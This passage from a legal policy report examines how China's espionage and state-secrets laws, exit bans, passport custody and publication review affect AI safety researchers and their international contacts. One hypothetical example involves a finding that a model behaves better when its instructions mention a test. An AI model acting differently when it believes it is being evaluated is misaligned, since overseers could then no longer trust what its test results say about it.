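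The trade secret offence dates from 2021 and does not require a connection to national security. A researcher who sends her employer's confidential test data to London without permission could commit it even if the state has no interest in the data.

Article 111 covers "intelligence" (情报) as well as state secrets. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as items that involve the nation's security and interests and that either are not public or should not be public under the relevant regulations (*Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*, partial translation by the CECC, a US congressional commission). An item does not need to be classified or have a catalogue entry, level or time limit to count as intelligence, so the safeguards described in the previous section do not apply to it.

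Under the same interpretation, a person who supplies a foreigner with a document that carries no secrecy marking is liable if she knew, or should have known, that it related to national security and interests. A missing marking is therefore a weak defence for someone who works on a government project. The court treats supplying intelligence as a minor case, with a maximum sentence of five years, unless it causes serious harm.

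Under this definition, it is hard to see what the new third category adds, because unpublished material that relates to national security and interests is already intelligence. That leaves mostly public material and physical objects such as seeds or minerals. A large compilation of public records might also fall into the third category. In practice, the category could make espionage easier to prove, since investigators relying on it would not have to show that the material was unpublished.

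### What investigators can do and what citizens must do

The state security organs can act before anyone is a suspect. Under Article 25, their officers may inspect the electronic devices, programs and tools of "relevant" individuals and organisations with approval from the head of a state security organ at city level or above. Article 26 gives them access to documents and data with the same approval, and the people concerned must cooperate. Article 28, by contrast, allows searches of a person or premises only on suspicion of espionage. A laboratory might therefore have to hand over its test records because investigators were interested in a foreign visitor, even if they had no interest in its own staff.

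Officers must show identification, and at least two must be present when they obtain data or seize property. They may collect only what the counter-espionage task requires. Officers may question a summoned person for up to eight hours, or up to 24 in complicated cases that could lead to detention or prosecution. They may delay notifying the person's family if notice could hinder the investigation. The ministry can also stop people from leaving the country.

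Article 16 requires every citizen and organisation to promptly report any espionage they discover. The law sets no penalty for an individual who fails to report, but Article 32 requires people to answer truthfully when investigators ask about espionage. Someone who knows that another person has committed an espionage crime and refuses to provide information about it faces up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, or prosecution if the refusal is itself a crime. A researcher may therefore have to give investigators her correspondence with a colleague. Article 8 also requires her to keep secret what she learns about counter-espionage work, so she may be unable to warn the colleague afterwards.

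When investigators suspect a crime, Article 38 gives the secrecy authorities the same role as under the State Secrets Law, and also has them decide whether material is intelligence. The article does not mention the third category, and it does not apply when the state security organ thinks the act does not amount to a crime. In those cases, the organ that investigates also appears to decide whether a document relates to national security and interests.

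In such cases, Article 54 allows the state security organ to issue a warning or detain a person for up to 15 days. It can also fine her up to 50,000 yuan, instead of or in addition to these penalties. If she gained 50,000 yuan or more, the fine can reach five times the gain. Her employer can also discipline her. Someone who knowingly helps another person's espionage with information, money, technology or premises faces the same penalties.

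An organisation can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, and the state security organ can recommend that regulators stop its business or revoke its licences. That possibility alone would give an AI company reason to restrict its staff's foreign contacts.

No court has to approve the detention beforehand. The person may state her case before the decision, then has 60 days to seek administrative review and, after the review, 15 days to sue. A 15-day detention would normally end before the review did.

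### How much the 2023 revision changed

US officials and several law firms saw the revision as a broad expansion of the law. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), a US government bulletin for businesses, warned that any document or data could count as relevant to China's national security. It listed academics and researchers among those who might face legal risk. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *China's New 'Anti-Espionage Law' Raises Complex Compliance Issues for Multinational Corporations* (2023) described the criteria for espionage as broad and the investigative powers as extensive. Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that information related to national security and interests now had the same protection as state secrets.

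Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who founded the translation site China Law Translate, disagreed in an essay called "Bad as it Ever Was". He accepted that the new category was unworkably vague and, on paper, a clear expansion. But he argued, in passages that The Register quotes, that the old definition was already so broad and vague that nobody could readily say what the new one added. Many of the amendments also wrote into law powers that the authorities had already acquired through regulations since 2014.

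Daum worried more about the addition to item 2, which he translates as seeking to align with an espionage organisation. He thought it might justify punishing casual contact with foreigners. The official translation, "surrendering to", suggests something much more serious, and the Chinese word (投靠) usually means going over to someone for protection or support. A conversation at a conference does not fit that meaning well, but the law does not define the word.

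In The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China’s revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023), he said the state security forces already had enormous discretion and that the revision "doubled down on that". He also expected a chilling effect on Chinese citizens who have contact with foreigners, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023).

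A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023) supports Daum on criminal liability. The firm says the new words about documents and data have arguably not changed what Article 111 can punish, because the court's 2001 interpretation already covered unmarked documents. It is less sure about administrative penalties. Criminal liability requires that the person knew or should have known what the document related to, but the revised law sets no such standard for these lesser penalties, so something like negligence might be enough.

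Daum and A&O Shearman are more convincing about prison sentences, since the revision did not change the Criminal Law, but their critics are more convincing about short detentions and fines, which the state security organs can now impose for espionage in general without a prosecution. The drafters also thought they were widening the law. In August 2022 the committee that introduced the bill called the concept of espionage unclear. By April 2023 the committee reviewing it had called the scope rather narrow and described the longer list of protected material as a moderate expansion.

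The law's exact wording may matter less than either side assumes. Cohen, a veteran scholar of Chinese law, points out in a note, *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, that the secret police can ignore any law when they want to. The wording still affects what employers forbid and what prosecutors must allege, but it is a poor guide to whom the authorities will investigate.

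### Prosecutions of scientists and engineers

The known cases involve far more than an ordinary exchange of research, but the record is incomplete because courts usually hear such cases in private and the authorities choose which ones to publicise.

In April 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a computer technician from Sichuan, to death. He had worked at a research institute specialising in cryptography. According to the report, he sold about 150,000 documents, many of them classified, to a foreign spy agency over several years. Nothing suggests that the material was public or that academic contact played any part. The case shows how severe the penalties can be, but it has little bearing on a researcher who shares test results.

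The case of Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, is much closer to research. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison over the sale of data on China's oil industry to an American consultancy, including a database of the locations of more than 30,000 oil and gas wells. Xue told the court that oil industries elsewhere publish information of this kind, but the court treated it as secret. It also convicted three Chinese citizens, two of whom worked at a research institute connected with PetroChina and received two and a half years each. This was a commercial sale rather than an academic exchange, but people in the field considered the material ordinary technical data. A researcher could wrongly assume the same about a dataset of AI test results.

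In a more recent case, involving physical material, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported in April 2024 that a former agricultural technology manager, identified only as Zhu, had sold five parent lines of rice for more than the normal price to a company that a foreign intelligence agency had set up in China. The case came from a larger operation in 2022 and 2023, in which the state security organs investigated nearly a hundred people and took action against 11 companies. Zhu had told contacts several times that selling seed abroad was illegal and could lead to a prison sentence. On this account he knew he was breaking the law, although the newspaper does not suggest that he knew who owned the company. Dealing only with local partners would not have protected him, because the buyer was registered in China.

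The clearest example of ordinary contact becoming evidence is the case of Dong Yuyu, an editor at the Party newspaper Guangming Daily who had met foreign diplomats and reporters for decades. The authorities detained him in February 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat. His family said that such meetings were a normal part of his job, The China Project reported. In November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years for espionage. According to his family, the judgment described Japanese diplomats he had met as agents of a spy organisation. If so, a meeting that both sides thought routine became criminal because of how the state classified the diplomat.

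There is no publicly known prosecution of a Chinese scientist solely for publishing or discussing AI safety research. In the scientific and technical cases, the authorities alleged a sale, a large transfer of data or dealings with a foreign intelligence agency. Dong's case suggests that people may still be at risk even if they take no money and pass on no secret documents.

### Sending an unclassified test result to London

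The law could cover the hypothetical researcher's result even if nobody has classified it, but not automatically. Whether it does depends mainly on what the result reveals and whether she was free to share it.

Suppose first that her company paid for the work, has released the model's weights and lets her share the result. She tells her colleague that the model behaves better when its instructions mention a test. He is a foreign party and her finding may be unpublished, but its connection with national security is weak because anyone can download the model and repeat the experiment. No rule obviously makes the transfer illegal, and a court would have to read "intelligence" very broadly to convict her under Article 111. Without the company's permission, the greater risk would be the trade secret offence, which carries up to five years in prison.

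A state contract changes this even if the project is unclassified. Suppose the police plan to use the model to sort emergency calls, and her report contains its failure rates on that task. The figures are not public and an attacker could use them, so a prosecutor could plausibly call them intelligence. If the police treat the report as a work secret, that would also support the argument that it should not be public. She knew who the client was, so she could hardly claim not to know about the connection to national security.

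How the exchange began also matters. If her colleague asked for the figures, or if his institute funds her, item 3 of the Counter-espionage Law fits easily. If she sent them unasked, the case for collusion is weaker. She could still go to prison, because Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes illegally providing secrets or intelligence for a foreign party and does not require collusion.

She could reduce the risk by sending only the general finding and a reference to the published Fudan paper, without figures, prompts or any mention of the client. She could not easily get a reliable answer in advance on whether the material counts as intelligence. Article 38 provides for that decision only after investigators suspect a crime, and for documents in the third category it does not say who decides.

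## Classified staff, passport custody and exit bans

Secrecy and espionage law mostly punishes people after information has leaked. China also controls the people who hold the information by vetting them for certain jobs and limiting when they may travel. Published law sets some of these controls, mainly for people whose posts involve state secrets. According to press reports, others apply to founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies who may do no classified work.

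### How a person becomes classified staff

Article 43 of the State Secrets Law defines classified staff (涉密人员) as people whose posts involve state secrets, and grades them as core, important or general according to how far their work involves secrets. The employer decides which posts count. Only state organs and organisations that handle state secrets have to make this decision, so a private AI company with no classified work has no classified staff in the legal sense.

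Under the State Council's implementing regulation, the employer must have its personnel department vet each candidate before she starts. The candidate must answer truthfully, and her former employers, her university and the authorities where she lives must cooperate when needed. The employer can also apply to the police or the state security organs for help. A candidate who fails cannot take the post, and one who passes is rechecked periodically.

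The law requires "good political quality and conduct" as well as competence, so the vetting covers political reliability. Neither the law nor the regulation gives criteria for judging it. A safety researcher who trained abroad or often writes papers with foreigners could reasonably expect questions about it, although neither text disqualifies anyone for foreign contact.

Classified staff must also take secrecy training and sign a pledge (保密承诺书). Signing it makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know that unmarked material related to national security.

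In return, the law says that staff whose lawful rights suffer for secrecy reasons should receive "corresponding treatment or compensation" under state rules. NPC Observer's comparison chart shows that this sentence first appeared in the final 2024 text and was not in the 2010 law or the 2023 draft. The regulation requires employers to set up a compensation system but gives no amounts. An employer could pay a monthly allowance fairly easily, but would have more trouble valuing the papers a researcher could not publish, which may be her largest loss.

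People can also learn a secret without holding a classified post. Under Article 21, the head of an organisation, or someone the head designates, can approve access for a person who needs it for work but is outside the group normally allowed to know the secret. A safety researcher who attends one classified briefing must keep the secret, but on the law's wording she does not become classified staff. A company with many classified projects might still prefer to classify a whole team's posts, since that is simpler than tracking who attended which meeting.

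### Travel while in a classified post

Article 45 requires classified staff to get approval before leaving China, with no exception for holidays or short trips. Officials must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests.

Under the regulation, the employer's personnel department and secrecy office give an opinion, and whoever has authority over personnel or foreign-affairs matters at that level then decides. The traveller takes secrecy training before leaving. While abroad, she must promptly report "relevant circumstances", which the regulation does not define. A lost laptop would surely count, and a stranger who kept asking about her test results probably would too.

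Classified staff who have approval to leave the country still need separate permission to take any document or device containing state secrets with them. Top-secret material generally may not leave at all.

Like officials who classify documents, the managers who give the opinion have reason to be cautious, because they can face sanctions after a leak but not for refusing a harmless trip. The law sets no deadline for a decision, so approval can arrive after a conference has ended, which has the same effect as a refusal. The law also sets out no procedure to appeal a decision.

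### After leaving a classified post

Someone who leaves a classified post enters a post-employment control period (脱密期), and the employer sets its length. Before she leaves, the employer must hold a reminder talk with her, take back classified documents and devices, cancel her access to classified systems and have her sign a second pledge.

Neither the law nor the regulation gives a length for any grade. Chinese secrecy guidance usually gives these ranges:

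| Grade | Material the post typically involves | Usual control period |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Top secret | Three to five years |
| Important | Highly secret | Two to three years |
| General | Secret | One to two years |

During this time she may not break the rules on taking jobs or travelling abroad (Article 46). The 2010 law mentioned only jobs, and the 2024 revision added travel, although employers may well have restricted it earlier. Guidance on the job limits commonly bars people from working for or advising foreign organisations and foreign-owned companies without approval. For a safety researcher, that could rule out jobs at a foreign-funded research group in Beijing as well as at a laboratory in London.

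If she leaves without permission, or seriously breaks the rules during the period, the employer must report her to the secrecy authorities, who decide with other departments what to do. The law does not list the possible measures. When the period ends, she can travel and change jobs like anyone else, but she must still keep the secrets she learned.

A core researcher who left in December 2026 could face restrictions until sometime between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Much of what she knew about a particular model would be out of date by then. Her knowledge of how the state used the model, or of weaknesses that later versions shared, could remain sensitive for longer.

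### Four travel controls that reports often confuse

News reports tend to call any obstacle to travel an exit ban. These obstacles differ legally, and the differences determine whom the affected person can ask for a decision and whether she can challenge it.

| Control | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip approval (State Secrets Law, Art. 45) | Holding a classified post | The body with authority over personnel or foreign affairs, on the employer's advice | Each trip while in post; limits continue in the control period | None specified | None specified |
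| Passport custody | A policy of the employer or supervising body | The employer or supervising body | As long as it keeps the passport | No general rule | Complaint to the employer, or a claim that it holds the passport unlawfully |
| Preventive exit ban (Counter-espionage Law, Art. 33) | A risk that the person will endanger national security, or cause major losses to national interests, after leaving | Ministry of State Security | "A certain period", with no stated maximum | In writing under Order 841, unless the security exception applies | None named in the article; Order 841 requires the notice to state any available |
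| Technology exit ban (Order 841, Art. 4) | A breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit set | In writing, unless the security exception applies | Whatever the notice states, normally administrative review and then a lawsuit |

The preventive ban in Article 33 is the broadest formal power because it does not require wrongdoing. The ministry only has to conclude that a citizen might do serious harm once abroad. The same article also lets state security organs at provincial level or above stop people they suspect of espionage from leaving. Similarly, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law bars citizens from leaving if a State Council department decides that their departure may endanger national security or interests.

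Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish an employer's custody of travel documents from an exit ban. In their account, which deals mainly with public officials, failing to get an employer's approval or to hand back a passport is generally an internal matter. An exit ban exists only once an authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. Even if an employer approves a trip, another authority can still lawfully stop the traveller at the border.

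The Next Web describes the passport requirement at AI companies as, in practice, an exit ban without judicial review. This is a fair account of the effect, since an employee can't travel abroad while her company holds her passport. But passport custody alone doesn't put her on a border list, and she might get her passport back by changing jobs, whereas a formal ban would still apply. A formal ban does involve an official decision that she can try to challenge, and there may be no such decision when a company keeps her passport informally.

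Passport custody has a clearer legal basis in the public sector. Song and Guan cite the Supervision Law, which counts managers in publicly funded education and research bodies as public officials. The head of a university laboratory could therefore come under the rules on officials' private travel, depending on her actual duties. An ordinary researcher in the same laboratory might not, although Fortune describes passport holds on academics as a long-standing practice. Private companies have a weaker basis for holding passports, since Article 2 of the Passport Law forbids any organisation or individual to withhold one unlawfully. A company could argue that its staff agreed to hand over their passports, but an employee who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse.

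### What Order 841 allows

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a bilingual text from a newsletter on Chinese politics, gives three grounds in Article 4 for stopping Chinese citizens from leaving:

- **Document fraud or illegal border crossing.** If the person has served administrative detention for this, the immigration authorities can ban her from leaving for six months to three years.
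- **Unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests.** A State Council department can impose a ban of six months to three years from the date of her return. So can the government of her home province, once a Chinese embassy or similar body has verified the facts.
- **Breaches of technology rules.** State Council departments, including the commerce ministry, can ban someone who breaks export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

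Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation* for the law firm DLA Piper, points out that only the technology ground has no time limit. The drafters set a three-year maximum for the other two grounds, so the omission is probably deliberate. A department could keep a ban in place for as long as it considered the person's knowledge sensitive.

The technology ground is also easier to meet than some press coverage suggests. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a ban as possible if the violation "endangers" industrial or technological security, but the Chinese text requires only that the violation *may* endanger it (可能危害). The text does not require a court or regulator to have punished the violation first, whereas the ground for document fraud applies only after detention. The department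 that wants the ban can apparently decide for itself whether there was a violation.

Much then depends on what counts as a breach. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. A researcher who explained a controlled training method to someone in London might therefore have exported it. A finding that a model behaves better when tested is much harder to classify as a technology, though the code and data behind it might qualify. If the government adopts the export controls on AI technologies that it proposed in October 2026, researchers will have more rules to comply with.

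Song and Guan also conclude that Order 841 does not let the authorities stop a person from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer. The text supports them, because the technology ground requires a breach. But this offers limited protection, since Article 33 of the Counter-espionage Law and Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law require only a risk, and a person's job is obvious evidence of what she knows. Song and Guan also advise companies to pay particular attention to AI research staff and people who hold core technical secrets. An AI researcher who has broken no rule should not face a ban under Order 841, but she can expect her employer to check her more closely than other travellers.

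The Cyberspace Administration of China offered a similar reassurance in September, saying the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities and not at ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News. This fits the wording of Article 4, but the statement was an online post from the internet regulator, and other departments decide on exit bans. The consultancy Trivium saw the order as another sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of key technology and know-how. Both accounts can be right, since the order could matter a great deal to a few thousand engineers without affecting almost all other travellers.

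Article 6 improves the procedure by requiring the authority behind any exit ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. Song and Guan say this brings decisions by different bodies under one procedure. But the authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Bans on technical staff nearly always have some connection to national security, so the exception could easily apply to the people who most need the notice.

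The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects most strongly to bans for conduct abroad. It points out that officials decide on these bans based on embassy reports, without a court, a charge or a defence. The ban starts when the person returns to China, so she may not know about it until then. HRIC fears that giving an interview or attending a rally could be enough for a ban. Article 4 does require "unlawful or criminal" activity, but it lets officials decide what that covers. A safety researcher who told a foreign audience about a dangerous fault in a Chinese government system would have reason to worry about such a ban even if she disclosed no controlled technology.

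Under Article 3 of Order 841, immigration officers may also ask about the purpose of a trip and require documents and electronic data to support it. They can refuse exit to anyone who makes false statements. A researcher who said she was going on holiday, to avoid questions about a workshop, could be refused exit for that alone. Anyone who writes an invitation letter for her is responsible for its accuracy.

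Order 837, a related regulation from earlier in 2026, covers outbound investment. It matters when a company moves a team abroad rather than when one employee takes a trip. Song and Guan advise companies to check the outbound-investment, export, data and employment rules before they relocate core technical staff or sell a business in a way that takes technology overseas. A Chinese AI company that wanted to open a safety laboratory in London and staff it from Beijing would therefore have to clear both the investment and each person's departure.

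### What the press has reported since 2025

The main reports all rely on anonymous sources. Many later articles repeat those reports, so the amount of coverage makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

**Advice against travel to the United States.** On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) summarised the report for Reuters. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the United States would detain executives to use in negotiations, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. They discouraged executives from visiting the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report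 their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

The warnings were advice, not a ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* says they came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based. The Journal also reported that a founder of a major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the Reuters summary does not say that anyone told him to decline.

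In March 2025, Osawa and Liu reported in The Information that DeepSeek executives had in recent weeks forbidden some research and development staff to travel abroad freely (*DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*). They cited three people familiar with the company. NDTV, relaying the report, said that DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees.

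Later accounts disagree about when this began and who was behind it. In May 2026, The Next Web wrote that the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year", but it appears to have the wrong year. The same article places the first passport collections in March, shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025. The Information's report also dates from March 2025, so the collections must have started by then.

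It is less certain who ordered the travel restrictions. Osawa and Liu attribute them to company executives. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state had imposed the policy, or how many employees it covered. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200, so the number was small in any case. Officials in Zhejiang were already screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management, and the same officials may well have encouraged the company to hold passports, though this is a guess. The evidence establishes that the company enforced the restrictions, but not that the government ordered them.

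The clearest report of an exit ban in the AI industry concerns Manus, a start-up with Chinese roots that had moved to Singapore and that the American company Meta had agreed to buy for $2 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) adds that both men lived in Singapore. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had summoned them to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules.

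Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* reports that three sources described the meeting, and that two of them said officials had then told the founders they could not leave the country during the review. The founders could still travel within China, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. A day after the report, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus* (2026).

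In April the government blocked the sale. Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving when they may face investigation. The Manus case therefore looks like an ordinary use of exit bans in a business inquiry that happened to involve an AI company. It predates Order 841 and offers little evidence about researchers who are not selling a company to a foreign buyer.

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that some staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms need approval to travel. The text at Bloomberg Law describes these staff as doing advanced AI work and as strategically important to China. It does not name the "relevant authorities" that must approve their trips.

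Bloomberg's sources attribute these restrictions to the government, which the 2025 DeepSeek report did not. Both accounts can be accurate if DeepSeek began holding passports in 2025 and government agencies added an approval requirement in 2026. Fortune says that the people affected include founders, researchers and executives, but that it is unclear whether officials select them by seniority or by role. It says the new requirement is to get approval for trips, while The Next Web says that staff at companies other than DeepSeek also have to hand over their passports. The evidence for passport custody outside DeepSeek is therefore weaker than for trip approval.

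Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that direct relatives of certain executives in AI and chipmaking need approval from Beijing even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). The requirement covers relatives of people whose work officials consider paramount to state security, including well-known founders and the heads of strategically important companies. It was unclear whether the families of everyone already under restrictions had to comply. Officials planned to add more names over time.

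Two of the sources said government agencies had already told several specialists to get their relatives' trips approved, according to InternetUA. Bloomberg suggested that the policy might push ambitious researchers to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, which would defeat part of its purpose. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, similarly told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May that incentives matter more than coercion for keeping talent.

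### The legal basis for the reported controls

No known published rule requires leading AI staff at private companies, as a group, to get approval before travelling. Song and Guan say Order 841 did not create a new system of exit approval. Bloomberg likewise treats the order as separate from the controls on AI staff, which began months before the order took effect. The order also cannot explain restrictions on people who have not been accused of breaking a rule.

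Article 45 of the State Secrets Law resembles the reported practice most closely, because it requires approval before each trip. It could well apply to staff at a company with classified contracts. But the company would first have to designate their posts as classified, vet the staff and have them sign pledges, and the press reports mention none of these steps. Article 45 also does not cover relatives, since being married to someone in a classified post does not make a person classified staff.

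The preventive powers fit the relatives somewhat better, because Article 33 of the Counter-espionage Law and Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law apply to any citizen whose departure might do harm, whatever their job. Officials might argue that having family abroad makes it easier for an executive to defect, or for a foreign government to put pressure on him. That argument would be a stretch for a child's school trip. Both articles let the authorities stop a particular person from leaving, but don't require anyone to ask permission in advance.

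Officials probably issue the requirement as an administrative instruction, and people probably obey because of the formal powers behind it. A founder who knows that a ministry can put him on a border list has good reason to ask before travelling. His company also has reason to cooperate, because it depends on the government for licences, contracts and permission to take foreign investment. This is an inference from the reports and the published law, and there may be an unpublished order that gives a more specific basis.

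Even if Song and Guan's reading is right, it gives AI staff little practical help. The reported controls select people largely by what they work on and how important they are, which is close to selecting by occupation. Occupation would be a poor ground for a ban under Order 841, but the controls do not appear to rely on that order. The Cyberspace Administration's reassurance is limited in the same way, because it concerns the new regulation, not the separate practice Bloomberg described.

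An informal requirement is also hard to challenge. If an official tells a company's managers that certain employees should not travel, and the managers present this as company policy, the employees have no written decision to take to administrative review or to court. An employee could still try to leave the country, but she would risk her job and perhaps a formal exit ban.

### Whether the controls reach safety researchers

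No Chinese AI safety researcher is publicly known to have had her passport taken, failed to get approval for a trip or faced an exit ban because of her work. The people named in these reports are founders and senior executives. Ji Yichao of Manus is a scientist, but he was reportedly banned from leaving over the sale of the company.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that safety researchers are free to travel. The reports identify very few people, and anyone under an unpublished restriction has good reason not to talk about it. Reporters could also easily miss safety researchers because the group is small, perhaps a few dozen people at the main companies by CMLKevin and Sun's estimate.

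Whether safety researchers are affected probably depends on how officials choose whom to restrict. If they choose people for their commercial or strategic importance, most safety staff would not be restricted, because companies have few of them and rarely put them in charge. If they choose people by access to sensitive information, safety researchers would be among the more obvious candidates, because someone who tests an unreleased model has to know what it can do and where it fails, and may know its weaknesses better than the engineers who trained it.

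University researchers face older controls, which depend on their employer and on whether they hold a management post. These controls may restrict travel more often than the new rules for company staff do, but they are not specific to AI.

Whether the hypothetical researcher can freely visit her colleague in London depends on her work. If her company does only its own research, no published rule requires her to get approval, but she could still be on an unpublished list or have a manager who holds her passport. An unclassified contract with a state body does not change this by itself, though it gives officials more reason to consider her sensitive. If her post is classified, she needs approval, and the restriction would usually last at least a year after she resigned.

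A researcher should know whether she has signed a secrecy pledge, and before travelling she can ask her employer whether her post is classified and whether there are any instructions about travel. But if an authority has imposed an exit ban and withheld notice on security grounds, she may learn of it only when an immigration officer turns her back at the airport.

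## Publishing safety research under secrecy rules

Chinese researchers are publishing more AI safety work, including results that reflect badly on Chinese models, but many of their employers must check a paper for secrets before releasing it. This check would matter far more in a classified AI programme, because much of the information that makes a safety finding useful would be secret.

### What Chinese researchers publish now

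Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an average of nearly 15 a month for the half-year before May 2024. The earlier figure is an average and the later ones cover single months, but that hardly explains a nearly fourfold rise. Twenty of the 28 main research groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

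In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published an evaluation of recent frontier models that covered seven kinds of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. For each risk, its researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

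Organizations close to the state also publish unwelcome results. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

Concordia AI's risk monitor also compares companies by name, and a Beijing organisation can evidently publish a comparison that is unfavourable to Chinese models. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that the monitor's index rose to record highs over one year in all four areas it covered, including a 50% rise for loss of control. The American GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk, while China's DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes before improving. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

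The companies themselves disclose much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have run tests privately. The count probably includes many minor versions that few developers anywhere would document separately. Even so, outsiders produce most of the public evidence about these models, which they can do largely because they can obtain the models.

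### Who has to review a paper

Article 35 of the State Secrets Law requires state organs and organisations that handle state secrets to carry out a secrecy review of anything they plan to make public. The 2010 version only required them to follow secrecy rules when releasing information. Large research universities usually do some classified work, so the duty probably covers most of the institutions that publish safety research. It does not cover private companies that do no classified work, though they may run similar checks to protect their trade secrets.

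The implementing regulation requires each organisation to name a reviewing body, set a procedure and review material item by item before publishing it. A safety paper often comes with code, test prompts and records of the model's answers. A careful reviewer would treat these as separate items and might clear the paper but hold back the prompts.

Neither text sets a deadline for the review or gives the author a right to appeal. If an organisation releases a secret without a review, or after a lax one, the people responsible can face disciplinary sanctions or prosecution. As with travel approval, a needless refusal carries no penalty, so a reviewer who doesn't understand the research has good reason to say no or to ask for cuts. This could easily happen in AI safety, because few secrecy officers would know which results are already widely known.

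The 2015 science and technology secrecy rules add two more specific duties:

- **Classified staff** must complete a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange. The wording covers everything they publish, so a researcher in a classified post would need clearance even for a paper on an unrelated subject.
- **An organisation carrying out a classified project** must review papers, patent applications, exhibitions and foreign exchanges that come out of the project. This applies whoever the author is.

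University forms for these reviews vary, but they usually ask for the paper's title, authors and funding source, and whether any of the work comes from a classified project. The project leader or supervisor typically signs first, then the department or the university's secrecy office approves and stamps the form. Many Chinese engineering journals ask for the stamped certificate before they will process a manuscript. Foreign journals and preprint servers generally do not, so for most AI safety papers the employer's review is the only one.

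Secrecy review is separate from ethics review, which the Science and Technology Progress Law requires research institutions, universities and companies to conduct. An ethics committee decides whether the research is acceptable, but its approval doesn't clear the results for publication. China has also issued specific rules on ethics review for AI, as *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes, so a researcher may need both ethics and secrecy approval for one experiment.

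### Publishers, websites and talks

Articles 33 and 34 of the State Secrets Law apply after the work leaves the author's employer. Article 33 requires publishers to follow secrecy rules when they edit, print or distribute journals and books, and requires the same of anyone who makes, copies, posts or spreads information online. The 2010 version referred only to editing and publishing information on public networks and in other media, so the new wording more clearly covers a researcher who posts a preprint or a colleague who shares it.

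Article 34 applies to network operators, which include companies that run websites and online services. An operator that finds a suspected leak must stop transmitting the material, keep records and report the leak to the secrecy authorities, the police or the state security organs. It must also delete the material if they ask. Under the implementing regulation, an operator that fails to act on a leak or to cooperate with an investigation can be fined up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases, and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan each.

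A Chinese site that hosts AI models or code would probably take down a disputed safety report without investigating first, because it only needs to suspect a leak and has no practical way to find out whether a test result is classified. Chinese authorities cannot so easily make a foreign preprint server delete a paper, which gives them more reason to rely on review before submission.

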